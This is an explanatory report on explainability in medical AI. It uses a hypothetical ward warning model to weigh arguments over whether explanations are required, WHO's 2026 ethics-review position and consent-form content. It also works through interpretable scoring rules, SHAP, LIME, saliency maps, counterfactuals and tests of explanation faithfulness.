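A supporter of London can answer that medicines also have different effects on people who were not in the trial, and that the remedy is to keep testing. Staff would indeed learn from a model's results that it was failing, whether or not anyone could explain it, but a faithful explanation could help them decide when to test again. If the hospital knew that the ward model relied on the make of the monitor, it would know to check the model before buying new monitors. Otherwise, it would have no reason to think that the purchase affected the model.

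### Are doctors any easier to explain?

Another version of the double standard argument concerns doctors rather than medicines. Doctors often cannot fully explain their own judgements, so a critic could say that a principle of explicability either condemns much of ordinary medicine or unfairly singles out AI.

Adams replies that people can explain a doctor's decision by its social environment, which might include the doctor's training and the hospital's rules. In Adams's view, rejecting such an explanation because it did not come from the doctor personally would create a new double standard, which would need its own justification.

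This reply may prove too much, because a model also has a social environment, including the company that built it and the hospital that bought it. If a nurse's training is enough to explain her decision, perhaps the company's account of how it chose its records and tested the model is enough to explain a warning. Disclosure alone would then satisfy the principle, and nobody would have to explain individual results. Adams could respond that we can roughly infer what a nurse looks for in a patient from her training, but may learn very little about what a model responds to from its history. That is plausible for the ward model, because the company probably never intended it to respond to the make of a monitor.

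A colleague can also ask the nurse why she called the doctor. Her answer may be incomplete, but some authors think that clinicians can at least offer useful information this way and that a black-box model cannot. Post hoc explanations are meant to fill that gap. Opponents reply that these explanations are "fool's gold" that produces false confidence and may increase automation bias. Cortese and colleagues see a similar danger in requiring explanations. If developers face ethical or legal pressure to explain every decision, some may build systems whose explanations always support the decision. They also suggest that the effort to explain might make deception less likely, so they do not see this danger as a reason to abandon explainability.

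Afnan, Hatherley, Quinn and their respective co-authors agree that post hoc explanations are flawed but, unlike most other critics, conclude that healthcare should use only interpretable models. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on how much accuracy would be lost. London and others argue that the most accurate models today are often the hardest to explain, while their opponents say that nobody has shown this trade-off convincingly. The ward researchers could help settle the question for their own study by testing a short scoring rule on the same patients. If it performed about as well as the company's model, there would be little reason to accept a black box.

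### What people may be owed

Some people object to the comparison with medicines because a medicine does not take part in a decision. A doctor who doesn't know how a tablet works can still say that she prescribed it because the patient has a certain disease and people with that disease do better when they take it. If a model recommends moving a patient to intensive care, the reason for choosing this patient may be inside the model, so the doctor may be unable to give it.

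Adams thinks that accountability in medicine requires someone to give reasons. Afnan and colleagues, like Heinrichs and Eickhoff, fear a "responsibility gap" in which a patient comes to harm and it would be unfair to blame either the developers or the staff. Holm adds that clinicians have a duty to consider the best evidence about their patient, which may include why an AI system reached its result.

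Others think that staff can meet these responsibilities without an explanation. Durán and Jongsma argue that a clinician is justified in relying on a system that is reliable enough. Kempt and Nagel accept that a doctor who disagrees with an unexplained system may be unable to resolve the disagreement responsibly, but suggest asking another doctor for a second opinion.

The ward study suits this second group fairly well. The warning only prompts a nurse to look at the patient. If she finds him struggling to breathe, the staff can give that as the reason for moving him, and nobody has to defend the score. A system that moved patients by itself would leave staff without a reason of their own. The case for an explanation is also stronger if nurses act on the score because they are too busy to check the patient.

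The comparison with medicines is even weaker outside healthcare. A patient and her hospital want roughly the same result, so evidence that a model helps patients like her is evidence that it may help her. But a job applicant and an employer may want different things, and software that usually selects good staff is no comfort to an applicant it rejects. She might reasonably want to know whether it rejected her for something untrue or irrelevant. A university committee reviewing a study of hiring software can't use London's argument without showing that the people being scored share in the benefit.

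### How the published arguments divide

Freyer et al. searched three databases for English-language papers from 2016 to 2024 on whether AI that supports medical decisions has to be explainable. They found 1,524 different documents and included 44. Of these, 27 opposed a general requirement that systems be interpretable or come with post hoc explanations, and 17 supported one. They did the review partly because they read the EU's AI Act as imposing such a requirement, although the passages they quote do not impose one.

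The two sides discuss many of the same topics but reach different conclusions. This table counts the papers that Freyer et al. cite for each reason. A paper can appear in several rows, and one appears on both sides of the trust row.

| Topic | Papers arguing against a general requirement | Papers arguing for one |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, shared decisions and patients' autonomy | 7: disclosure is enough | 8: patients and staff need explanations |
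| Trust and acceptance | 6: disclosure can support them | 7: people will not trust or accept unexplained systems |
| Responsibility | 3: staff can act responsibly without explanations | 6: nobody can be accountable without them |
| Finding bias | 3: explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient | 4: explanations help |
| Comparison with existing medicine | 4: much of medicine is unexplained too | 3: the comparison fails |
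| Accuracy | 3: explainability may reduce it | 2: nobody has properly shown this |
| Effect of post hoc explanations | 6: they add uncertainty and false confidence | 1: they reduce false hope and unsuitable treatment |

More authors on both sides rely on arguments about consent and trust than on the well-known comparison with medicines. Opponents' worry that explanations will mislead is far stronger than supporters' hope that they will help. Supporters who want explanations for the sake of consent have to address this worry, because a patient learns nothing useful from a wrong explanation.

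The count of 27 to 17 is weak evidence about which side is right, because it counts published papers regardless of how good their arguments are. Freyer et al. excluded 12 papers for not stating what standard AI should meet, so undecided people had little chance of being counted. Only one reviewer screened the papers, and the review covers only healthcare.

The split also overstates how much the two sides disagree. Of the 44 papers, 30 set one standard for every situation. Of these, 17 do not require explanations and mostly call for disclosure and statistical testing instead, while 13 require explanations or interpretable models. In the other 14, the standard depends on circumstances such as the risk, the available alternatives or what patients value. Freyer et al. note that the papers may agree more than their totals imply, because some authors may mean much the same thing by "transparency"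 as others do by "explainability".

One of the arguments from circumstances comes from Kempt and colleagues, who think that regions with few medical experts may accept less explainable AI until access improves. For someone who would otherwise see no specialist, an unexplained but well-tested system could be a great improvement. But the argument is uncomfortable because poorer patients would then receive the systems that richer hospitals consider too opaque. A committee should at least ask whether the researchers chose the site because patients there have few alternatives.

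### WHO's position in 2026

WHO came close to London's view in its 2026 report on ethics review. In a passage on weighing risks and benefits, it said that explaining how an algorithm reaches its conclusions may be impossible and may also be "neither relevant nor necessary". It added that explainability may be a poor foundation for decisions and that people can make ethical judgements without understanding the algorithm.

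These claims have different consequences. If an explanation is impossible, it makes no sense to demand one, but a committee could still conclude that nobody should use the system. If an explanation is irrelevant or unnecessary, its absence gives the committee no reason to refuse the study. Relevance and necessity depend on the study. An explanation of the pneumonia model would have been highly relevant, because it would have revealed a danger to patients with asthma. A committee that relies on WHO's statement should therefore say which claim applies to the study and why.

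The passage also appears in a discussion of research that uses AI to analyse large sets of health data, often without any contact with patients, so it may not fully apply to a study like the ward trial, in which the model affects care. WHO still demands disclosure. In the same passage, it complains that companies may refuse to share their internal assessments of how well an algorithm performs, which a committee needs to judge the risks.

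WHO deals separately with consent to research on AI tools, which clearly includes the ward trial. It concludes, for two reasons, that participants may not need to know exactly how the algorithm reaches its decisions. First, researchers already test medicines and vaccines that nobody can fully explain, and this does not make those trials unethical. Second, even if researchers could explain the algorithm, the explanation might not affect a participant's decision about whether to take part.

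The comparison with medicines works better here than in the wider debate, because someone who joins a trial is agreeing to help test something uncertain. But if nobody knew how a trial drug worked, honest researchers would tell participants so. The hospital should likewise tell patients that nobody can fully explain the model, even if it need not try to explain it. WHO's other reason also has limits, because although few patients would change their minds after learning how the model combines blood pressure with breathing rate, some might if they learned that the reasons on the nurses' screen could be false.

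The 2026 position is in tension with WHO's 2021 principle that developers should make AI systems as explainable as possible. WHO has not withdrawn that principle, and it lists committees' failure to apply its AI principles as a current weakness of ethics review. The two positions are compatible if the 2021 principle is a goal for developers and the 2026 report describes what committees can do without. A committee could then approve the ward study without a full explanation of the model and still ask whether the company could have made it easier to explain.

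The expert group behind the 2026 report included people from both sides of the debate. London was a member, and a co-chair was Effy Vayena, whom Freyer et al. cite for the view that communicating meaningful details is fundamental to medical ethics. This may help explain why WHO asks for quite a lot of information in consent forms but not the explanation itself.

### What patients would need to know

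People who put testing before explanation would want the ward study's consent form to focus on the evidence. It would state that the company has tested the model only on its own data, and report how many deteriorating patients the model missed in those tests and how often it raised false alarms. It would also state that nobody yet knows whether the warnings help patients on this ward. The form would not have to describe how the model works.

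WHO's longer list would have the consent form describe, in plain language, the central role of AI, its risks and its possible benefits. The form would also identify the type of model the hospital is using and explain how such models generally work, so even WHO expects a little explanation. Patients would learn that a company developed the model, whether that company will have access to their data, and whether it may use the data to train other models. If nobody can remove the data from a model afterwards, the form should disclose this before the patient agrees.

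Cortese and colleagues' position implies adding information about the explanations wherever it affects a patient's safety or choice. It does in this study, because a nurse who reads three convincing but false reasons may waste time on the wrong problem.

If explicability is a principle in its own right, the form should also cover responsibility. It should name who is responsible for the model and who will answer if a patient asks why a warning changed her care, and disclose the limits of what that person can explain. The committee could not rely on the form alone, because a patient's agreement does not make the model more explicable. It would still have to decide whether the study's value outweighed the model's lack of explicability. Afnan, Hatherley and Quinn would go further and ask the hospital to replace the model with an interpretable one, however good the form was.

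All of these views give the hospital grounds to be honest about the three reasons on the screen, because supporters of testing worry about false confidence and supporters of explanation want true explanations. Until the researchers have evidence that the reasons are faithful, the form could say: "When the software warns staff about you, it will also show them three reasons. We do not yet know whether these are the real reasons for the warning."

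## How are explanations of AI results produced?

To check whether the three reasons on the nurses' screen are the real ones, people need to know how the software produces them. The reasons come from the model itself if it is interpretable. There are several methods for explaining a black box, and they can give different reasons for the same warning because they calculate different things.

### Models that people can read

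Doctors have developed hundreds of scoring rules, according to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A scoring rule adds up a few whole numbers and converts the total into a risk. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives an example from criminal justice that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. It adds points for earlier arrests and for being 18 to 24 at release, and takes one away from anyone aged 40 or over. A score of 1 means a risk of 50% and a score of 2 means 73.1%, which fits this curve:

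$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}-1)}}$$

An algorithm chose the points in the rule, although the rule looks as if a person made it up. The algorithm searched for whole numbers that fitted past records well, with a penalty for each extra item.

*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) builds a larger rule for intensive care in a similar way. One version uses 15 variables, most of them measured in the first 24 hours. A patient over 80 gets 13 points for age, and a total of 67 points means a 50% risk of dying in hospital. The researchers can also constrain the score so that a worse reading, such as a more dangerous blood result, never lowers it.

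A short decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. Rudin's example is a rule list, which is a tree whose questions come one after another. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The algorithm that wrote the list looks for the smallest value of

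$$\text{share of cases it gets wrong}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if this reduces the errors by at least one percentage point.

Additive models are more flexible. They have the form

$$f(x)=g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_k(x_k)$$

where each $x$ is an input, such as breathing rate, and each $g$ is a curve that shows how much that input adds at every level. People can look at the curves one at a time. An additive version of the pneumonia model would have shown asthma lowering the risk, and a doctor could have spotted the fault before anyone used the model. But a purely additive model cannot represent a danger that arises only from a combination of readings. Its designers can add terms for pairs of inputs, though every extra term makes the model harder to read.

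None of these forms suits images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin describes a neural network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts from its training images. It might identify a bird's species because the bird's head and throat resemble those typical of that species. The network computes its answer from these similarities, so they are the actual reasons for the answer.

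### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. One reason she gives is that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes when the data are a table of meaningful measurements. On records from a Florida county, the three-rule list above did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use and that needs more than 130 pieces of information. In a 2018 contest to explain black-box predictions of credit default, interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes, and an additive model won a prize.

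Rudin also gives a reason to expect this. For many datasets, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate, because the data are too limited to show which is best. If the set of accurate models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This doesn't guarantee that a simple model exists for any particular problem or that anyone can find it.

Rudin also argues that any explanation simpler than the black box it describes must be wrong somewhere. A completely faithful explanation would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation can also reproduce a model's results without reproducing its reasons. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the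 data.

The claim that every explanation must be wrong is too strong. "The make of the monitor raised this score" could be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the ward model. Rudin's point is strongest against explanations meant to imitate the whole model. It is also useful as a warning that agreement between two sets of results is poor evidence that they have the same causes.

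Rudin thinks that companies keep selling black boxes partly because nobody would pay for a rule that fits on a card. One proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would make developers report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, which would force them to try some and would cost the company behind the ward model very little.

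### Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

Later comparisons partly support Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better, though neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs. Only 25 of those datasets came from health research, and most of the networks whose size was reported were small by today's standards.

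Zhu and colleagues provide the closest comparison to the ward study. They built their scores on one public collection of intensive-care records and tested them on another. The scores beat the established hospital scores OASIS and SAPS II and roughly matched another, APACHE IV, with at most a third as many parameters. They also report that the scores performed about as well as black-box models. Rudin co-wrote the paper, so an independent test would be welcome.

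*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. It compared 16 models on 51 carefully chosen datasets. One was a modern additive model, but the methods the paper singles out as strong are black boxes: deep neural networks, combinations of many decision trees and, on smaller datasets, pretrained models. The ranking depends on how often one model beats another, not by how much, so some differences could be too small to matter to a patient.

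The loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model instead of a black box is sometimes very large. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores between 0 and 1 on seven datasets. On one dataset, logistic regression, a simple additive model, scored 0.782 and the best black box scored 0.815. On another, the scores were 0.358 and 0.974. But a decision tree, which is also interpretable, scored 0.932 on that second dataset, so most of the loss came from choosing the wrong interpretable model.

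*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for problems where the answer is one of two categories, such as whether a patient will deteriorate. The properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would work best. The ward researchers would therefore have to try several methods on their own records. TabArena's general rankings are an even weaker guide for them because they leave out data with repeated readings over time, which is what a ward produces.

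### Shapley values

If the hospital keeps its black box, the three reasons will probably come from feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the result. One widely used method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's score and an average score.

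The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a reference group of patients and work out their average score.
2. Choose some inputs to treat as known. Keep the patient's own values for those, fill in the others from the reference patients, run the model each time and average the results.
3. Repeat this for every possible set of known inputs.
4. For each input, see how much the average changes when that input joins each set of the others, and take a weighted average of the changes.

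As a formula, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a set that does not include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average from step 2. The fraction looks complicated but has a simple meaning. If the inputs became known one at a time in random order, it is the chance that exactly the inputs in $S$ would come before $i$.

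Suppose that a model uses only two inputs, breathing rate and lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood of seriously ill patients. It gives one patient a risk of 40%. The hospital could compare him with ordinary ward patients or with patients in intensive care:

| | Ward patients as reference | Intensive-care patients as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with nothing known | 10% | 25% |
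| Lactate known | 22% | 28% |
| Breathing rate known | 16% | 34% |
| Both known | 40% | 40% |
| Lactate's share | 18 points | 4.5 points |
| Breathing rate's share | 12 points | 10.5 points |

With ward patients as the reference, lactate adds 12 percentage points if it comes first (10% to 22%) and 24 if it comes after breathing rate (16% to 40%), so its share is the average, 18. Breathing rate adds 6 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes after lactate, so its share is 12. The starting value and the two shares add up to the prediction (10 + 18 + 12 = 40).

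With intensive-care patients as the reference, lactate adds 3 or 6 points, an average of 4.5, and breathing rate adds 9 or 12, an average of 10.5. The total is again 40, and the patient, the model and the prediction are the same, but the main reason has changed from lactate to breathing rate. This could happen if high lactate is rare on the ward and common in intensive care, so that it sets him apart only from the ward patients.

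Both answers are correct, but they explain different things. Using the ward figures explains why his risk is higher than a typical ward patient's, which is presumably what the nurse wants to know. If the company used intensive-care patients instead, the screen would list breathing rate first and nobody on the ward could tell why. The protocol therefore has to state both the explanation method and the reference group, because a claim such as "the main reason was lactate" is incomplete without them.

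Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only shares that satisfy three reasonable conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if a change to the model makes that input matter at least as much as before. The proof does not pick out one true explanation, because it applies only after someone has decided how to calculate the averages, and both columns of the table meet its conditions.

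### What a list of shares leaves out

Step 2 also involves a choice that can make the explanation show a reason the model never used. The method described above fills in unknown inputs regardless of the known ones, and *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) uses it. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) instead averages only over cases that match the known inputs. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in this second way, but they also suggested treating the inputs as independent to simplify the calculation, which gives the same result as the first method.

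Suppose the ward model ignores breathing rate and gives a score of 40% to everyone on one make of monitor and 10% to everyone else. A fifth of the reference patients are on that make, so the average score is 16%. Three fifths of the fast-breathing patients are on it, so their average is 28%. A fast-breathing patient on that monitor scores 40%, which is 24 points above the overall average. If the explanation method fills in missing values without regard to the patient's known ones, it attributes all 24 points to the monitor. If it averages over matching cases instead, it attributes 18 points to the monitor and 6 to breathing rate, because fast-breathing patients are more likely to be on that monitor. A nurse would then see breathing rate as a reason for the score, although the model never used it.

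Filling in values regardless of a patient's other readings creates patients who could hardly exist, such as someone with a dangerously low oxygen level whose other readings are all perfect. The model may never have been trained on data from any similar patient, so its score for such a patient can be almost arbitrary.

Shapley values also do not show how inputs work together. In the ward column, lactate alone adds 12 points and breathing rate alone adds 6, but together they add 30. The other 12 come from the combination, and the method splits them equally, giving shares of 18 and 12. A second model could give 28% when only lactate is known and 22% when only breathing rate is known, with the same 10% when neither is known and 40% when both are. Its inputs have no extra effect in combination, but the shares are still 18 and 12. A nurse looking at the two shares could not tell which model she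 had, even though, if the patient had ordinary lactate instead, his average score would be 16% with the first model and 22% with the second.

Exact calculation is often impractical because each extra input doubles the number of sets, and 30 inputs already give more than a billion. Marzouk and colleagues note that fast exact methods exist for decision trees, but that the problem is NP-hard for neural networks, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Software therefore usually estimates the shares from a sample of sets. Two runs on the same patient may then rank different inputs third, which matters if the screen shows only the top three.

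### Local surrogate models

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a black box for cases close to the one in question. The best-known method for making one is LIME. As Lundberg and Lee describe it, the software makes many variants of the case by switching inputs off, for example by deleting words from a text or replacing patches of an image with the average of their surroundings. It runs the black box on each variant and gives more weight to variants close to the original. Then it fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum, and presents the numbers in that formula as the explanation. The software looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

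$$L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $L$ measures how badly $g$ matches it, $\pi_x$ sets the weight of each variant and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity.

The choice of weights changes the explanation for the patient with a 40% risk. With ward patients as the reference, the four variants have scores of 10%, 22%, 16% and 40%. If all four variants count equally and there is no penalty, the best formula starts at 7% and adds 18 points for lactate and 12 for breathing rate. The 18 and 12 points are the Shapley shares, but the formula's total is 37% instead of 40%, because a plain sum can't capture the combined effect of the two inputs. If each switched-off input halves a variant's weight, lactate gets 20 points and breathing rate 14, and the total is 38.7%.

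Lundberg and Lee say that LIME sets its weights by rules of thumb. They worked out which weights would produce Shapley values, and the resulting method, Kernel SHAP, is a common way to estimate those values. Its weights force the formula to match the black box exactly when all inputs are on and when all are off.

LIME is useful for finding out how a model behaves for cases similar to one patient's. It cannot show what the model does with very different patients, and even for similar cases it can mislead if the score changes abruptly, because the surrogate smooths out the change. A protocol that uses LIME should specify what replaces an input that is switched off and how the software determines which variants are close.

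### Maps of images

When a model reads a scan, its explanation is often a coloured map laid over the picture. In the simplest gradient method, the software calculates for each pixel how quickly the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker:

$$m_i=\left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the model's score for a category $c$, such as "tumour", and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$. The pixels with the largest values appear brightest on the map. One backward pass through the network gives all the values, so the method is fast.

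The map shows where a tiny change would affect the score most, which may not be where the score came from. Many models convert evidence into a probability with an S-shaped curve, whose slope at probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$. The slope is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.001 at 99.9%. When the probability is close to 100%, even the pixels that raised it may therefore have very small gradients. DeepLIFT, another method for neural networks, avoids this by comparing the image with a reference input and dividing the whole difference in score among the pixels. The user has to choose the reference, which raises the same problem as in the Shapley example.

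Rudin's main objection is that a saliency map shows which part of an image a network uses, but not how the network uses it. In one example, a single photograph of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Seen alone, the husky map seems to show that the network has recognised a dog. Rudin criticises researchers who show maps only for the correct answer, because this gives false confidence in both the map and the model. Likewise, a radiologist who sees a bright patch over a tumour learns that the area affected the score, but not whether the network responded to the tumour's shape or to a marker drawn beside it.

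Maps are better at revealing that a model has used something irrelevant. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that picked up the word "portable" printed on the image, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the state of the lungs. A map with a bright spot over the word would have made a radiologist suspicious. Rudin distrusts post hoc explanations but says that one would have exposed this fault.

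### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the result. Rudin's example is a rejected borrower who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The software looks for the altered case $x'$ that is closest to the real case $x$ and falls on the other side of the decision threshold $t$. For a ward warning, that means

$$\min_{x'} d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x')<t$$

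where $d$ measures the distance between two cases.

This method needs no reference group, and anyone with access to the model can check the claim by running the model on the altered case. But the result depends on $d$. Suppose the ward warning would have disappeared if the patient's lactate had been 2.5 instead of 4, or if he had taken 20 breaths a minute instead of 28. To decide which change is smaller, someone has to say how many breaths a minute equal one unit of lactate. The screen may show only the smaller change, and the nurse would then think the other reading did not matter.

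Rudin points out that the smallest change can also differ from person to person. One borrower could easily pay off $1,000 but not find a better job, while for another the reverse could be true. The lender's software has no information about either borrower's circumstances beyond its data. A counterfactual may also describe something nobody can change. "You would have got an interview if you were ten years younger" gives a job applicant nothing they can act on to get an interview, although it would be strong evidence for a complaint about discrimination.

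### Causes in the model and causes in the patient

Rudin observes that "explanation" in this field means an account of how a model works, not how the world works. The difference is easy to miss on a ward. If a screen lists "breathing rate 28" as the reason for a warning, a nurse may reasonably conclude that fast breathing is endangering the patient, but the software has only calculated that the reading raised the score behind the warning.

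An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead people about the world. A faithful attribution for the pneumonia model would show that asthma lowered a patient's score, but a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people would have been dangerously wrong. A counterfactual is even easier to misread because it sounds like advice. A sedative might bring the ward patient's breathing rate down to 20 and switch off the warning, but it could also stop him getting enough oxygen.

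A better explanation method would not solve this, because all these methods examine only the model, not the patient. Researchers would need a trial to find out whether lowering lactate helps. The protocol should therefore not describe the three reasons as causes of deterioration or suggest that staff treat them directly. A heading such as "Readings that raised this score, compared with other ward patients" would be accurate if the hospital had used SHAP with that reference group and had evidence that the shares were faithful.

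## How can the accuracy of an explanation be tested?

Researchers have to experiment to test whether the three reasons on the nurses' screen are faithful to the model. They can change the inputs, scramble the model, repeat the explanation or compare it with another one. Several of these tests are good at exposing false explanations, but none can prove that an explanation is true. How often an explanation agrees with the model, the figure developers most like to quote, is among the weakest evidence that it is faithful.

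### Why 93% agreement can mean very little

Suppose the company builds a short decision tree that imitates the ward model. It tells the committee that the tree explains the model because the two agree on 930 of 1,000 patients. The full results are:

| | Ward model warns | Ward model does not warn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree warns | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Tree does not warn | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

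Nearly all the agreement comes from patients who get no warning from either the ward model or the tree. A rule that never gave a warning would agree with the ward model on 920 patients, or 92%, and would explain nothing. The tree does one percentage point better. It reproduces 30 of the 80 warnings, misses 50 and adds 20 that the ward model did not give. If a nurse asks about one of the 50 missed warnings, the tree cannot explain it, because it predicts no warning for that patient.

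A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If the tree and the model gave warnings at these rates but independently of each other, they would agree on 87.8% of patients (0.08 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.878). So

$$\kappa=\frac{0.93-0.878}{1-0.878}\approx 0.43$$

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is a much less impressive number than 93%.

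The committee cannot judge from the 93% how bad the tree is. With 70 disagreements in total, the tree could have reproduced only 10 of the 80 warnings and added no false ones, or reproduced all 80 and added 70 false ones. The committee needs all four numbers in the middle of the table.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

A tree that reproduced almost every warning could still give the wrong reasons. Suppose that, among 1,000 past patients, 200 breathed fast and 200 were on one make of monitor, with 190 patients in both groups. One model warns about everyone who breathed fast, and another warns about everyone on that make of monitor. Their warnings differ for only 20 patients: the ten who breathed fast on other monitors and the ten who breathed normally on this one. If the same number of patients in each group of ten later deteriorated, the two models are equally accurate.

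A faithful explanation of one model would be "breathing rate", and a faithful explanation of the other would be "make of monitor". Both are correct because they describe different models, and the accuracy figures give no reason to prefer one model to the other. Each model also reproduces 190 of the other's 200 warnings, so the company could present either as an explanation of the other and report 98% agreement. Rudin argues that limited data often leave many models almost equally accurate, so this situation may be common.

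If the hospital bought new monitors, only the breathing model would keep working, and the difference would become obvious. Researchers can find out sooner by looking at patients like the 20 on whom the models disagree. The committee should also ask which version of the model the researchers tested. If the company retrains the model, the reasons for its predictions may change even if its accuracy doesn't, and evidence about the old explanations would then be out of date.

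### Removing the inputs said to matter

A more direct test is to change the inputs that an explanation names and see what happens to the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods with a checklist for reporting them, describes the two usual measures. If $R$ is the set of inputs named in the explanation, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }R)$$

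$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(\text{only }R)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the inputs named in the explanation are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those inputs are kept, so a low value is good.

The test detects the false reasons described earlier. A model might give a score of 40% to everyone on one make of monitor and 10% to everyone else, while its screen lists breathing rate and blood pressure as the reasons for the 40%. If the researchers replace both readings with ordinary values, the score stays at 40%, so comprehensiveness is zero. If they change the make of the monitor instead, the score drops by 30 percentage points.

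Unfortunately, the two measures can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, which is a practical problem for anyone auditing a system. This can happen even with a very simple model. Suppose a model starts at 10%, adds 10 points for high lactate, and adds 20 points if a patient has both fast breathing and low blood pressure. A patient with all three scores 40%. One explanation names breathing rate as the main reason, and another names lactate:

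| Explanation | Score without the named input | Score with only the named input |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 20% | 10% |
| Lactate | 30% | 20% |

Breathing rate scores higher on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the prediction by 20 points rather than 10. Lactate scores higher on sufficiency, because the prediction from lactate alone is closer to 40%. Shapley values would be equal, at 10 points for each of the three inputs. A company that could choose its measure after seeing the results could make either explanation look better, so the protocol should name the measure in advance.

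Some measures also favour certain methods by design. One common check is whether the shares in an explanation add up to the difference between the patient's score and the reference score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods designed to have this property pass automatically. Exact Shapley values always pass, whatever the reference group, so if the company reports that its SHAP shares add up, the committee learns nothing about the reasons for the patient's score.

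### What replaces a missing input?

A hospital model usually cannot run without a blood pressure value, so a test that removes this input has to replace it with something else. Researchers might use zeros, random noise or a plausible guess. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examined tests that delete or insert parts of an input step by step, and found that the ranking of explanation methods is highly sensitive to the replacement used, so a method that ranks first with one replacement may not rank first with another.

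Zeros would be a very poor choice on the ward, because a blood pressure of zero would create another impossible patient, whose score would be almost arbitrary.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for calling an explanation faithful. The explanation must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when researchers make certain changes to the input, and the changes must be of a kind that the model's training prepared it for. This definition is useful because researchers who call an explanation faithful must also say which changes they tried and how close the predictions were.

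In the earlier Shapley example, whether the explanation passes depends on the tolerance. With ward patients as the reference, lactate's share of the 40% score was 18 points and breathing rate's was 12. But replacing only lactate with values from the reference patients lowers the score by 24 points, to 16%, and replacing only breathing rate lowers it by 18 points. Each share therefore underestimates the effect of replacing that input alone by 6 points, so the explanation passes with a tolerance of 10 points and fails with a tolerance of 5. The two shares together exactly predict the effect of replacing both inputs.

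Another way to avoid strange inputs is to retrain the model without the inputs said to matter and see how much worse it gets. The problem with this method, known as "remove and retrain", is that it tests a new model. A model retrained without the make of the monitor might do just as well by using some other sign of which hospital the patient was in, even though the original relied heavily on the make. The method also requires the company's cooperation, since the hospital cannot retrain a secret model.

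### Current scores

Free software makes many of these tests easy to run. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses the Quantus toolkit, which includes a "Faithfulness Estimate" scored from −1 to 1. The software changes inputs and checks whether those given larger shares in the explanation have larger effects on the prediction. A protocol for the ward study could report this score and what the software used to fill in missing readings.

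*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features inside a language model by changing the features and measuring the effects. In the simpler of its two set-ups, the correlation between the importance SHAP gave a feature and the size of its effect was 0.256. The paper calls this moderate, but a correlation of this size leaves most of the variation in the effects unexplained. For the direction in which a feature pushes the result, the correlation was −0.054, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The weights of a simple linear model did much better on direction, with a correlation of 0.410.

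These figures come from a language model's internal features and may not apply to a table of vital signs, but they are a reason to test importance and direction separately. A nurse who reads "blood pressure" under a warning will assume that it raised the score. If it lowered the score, the explanation has misled her, even though blood pressure was important.

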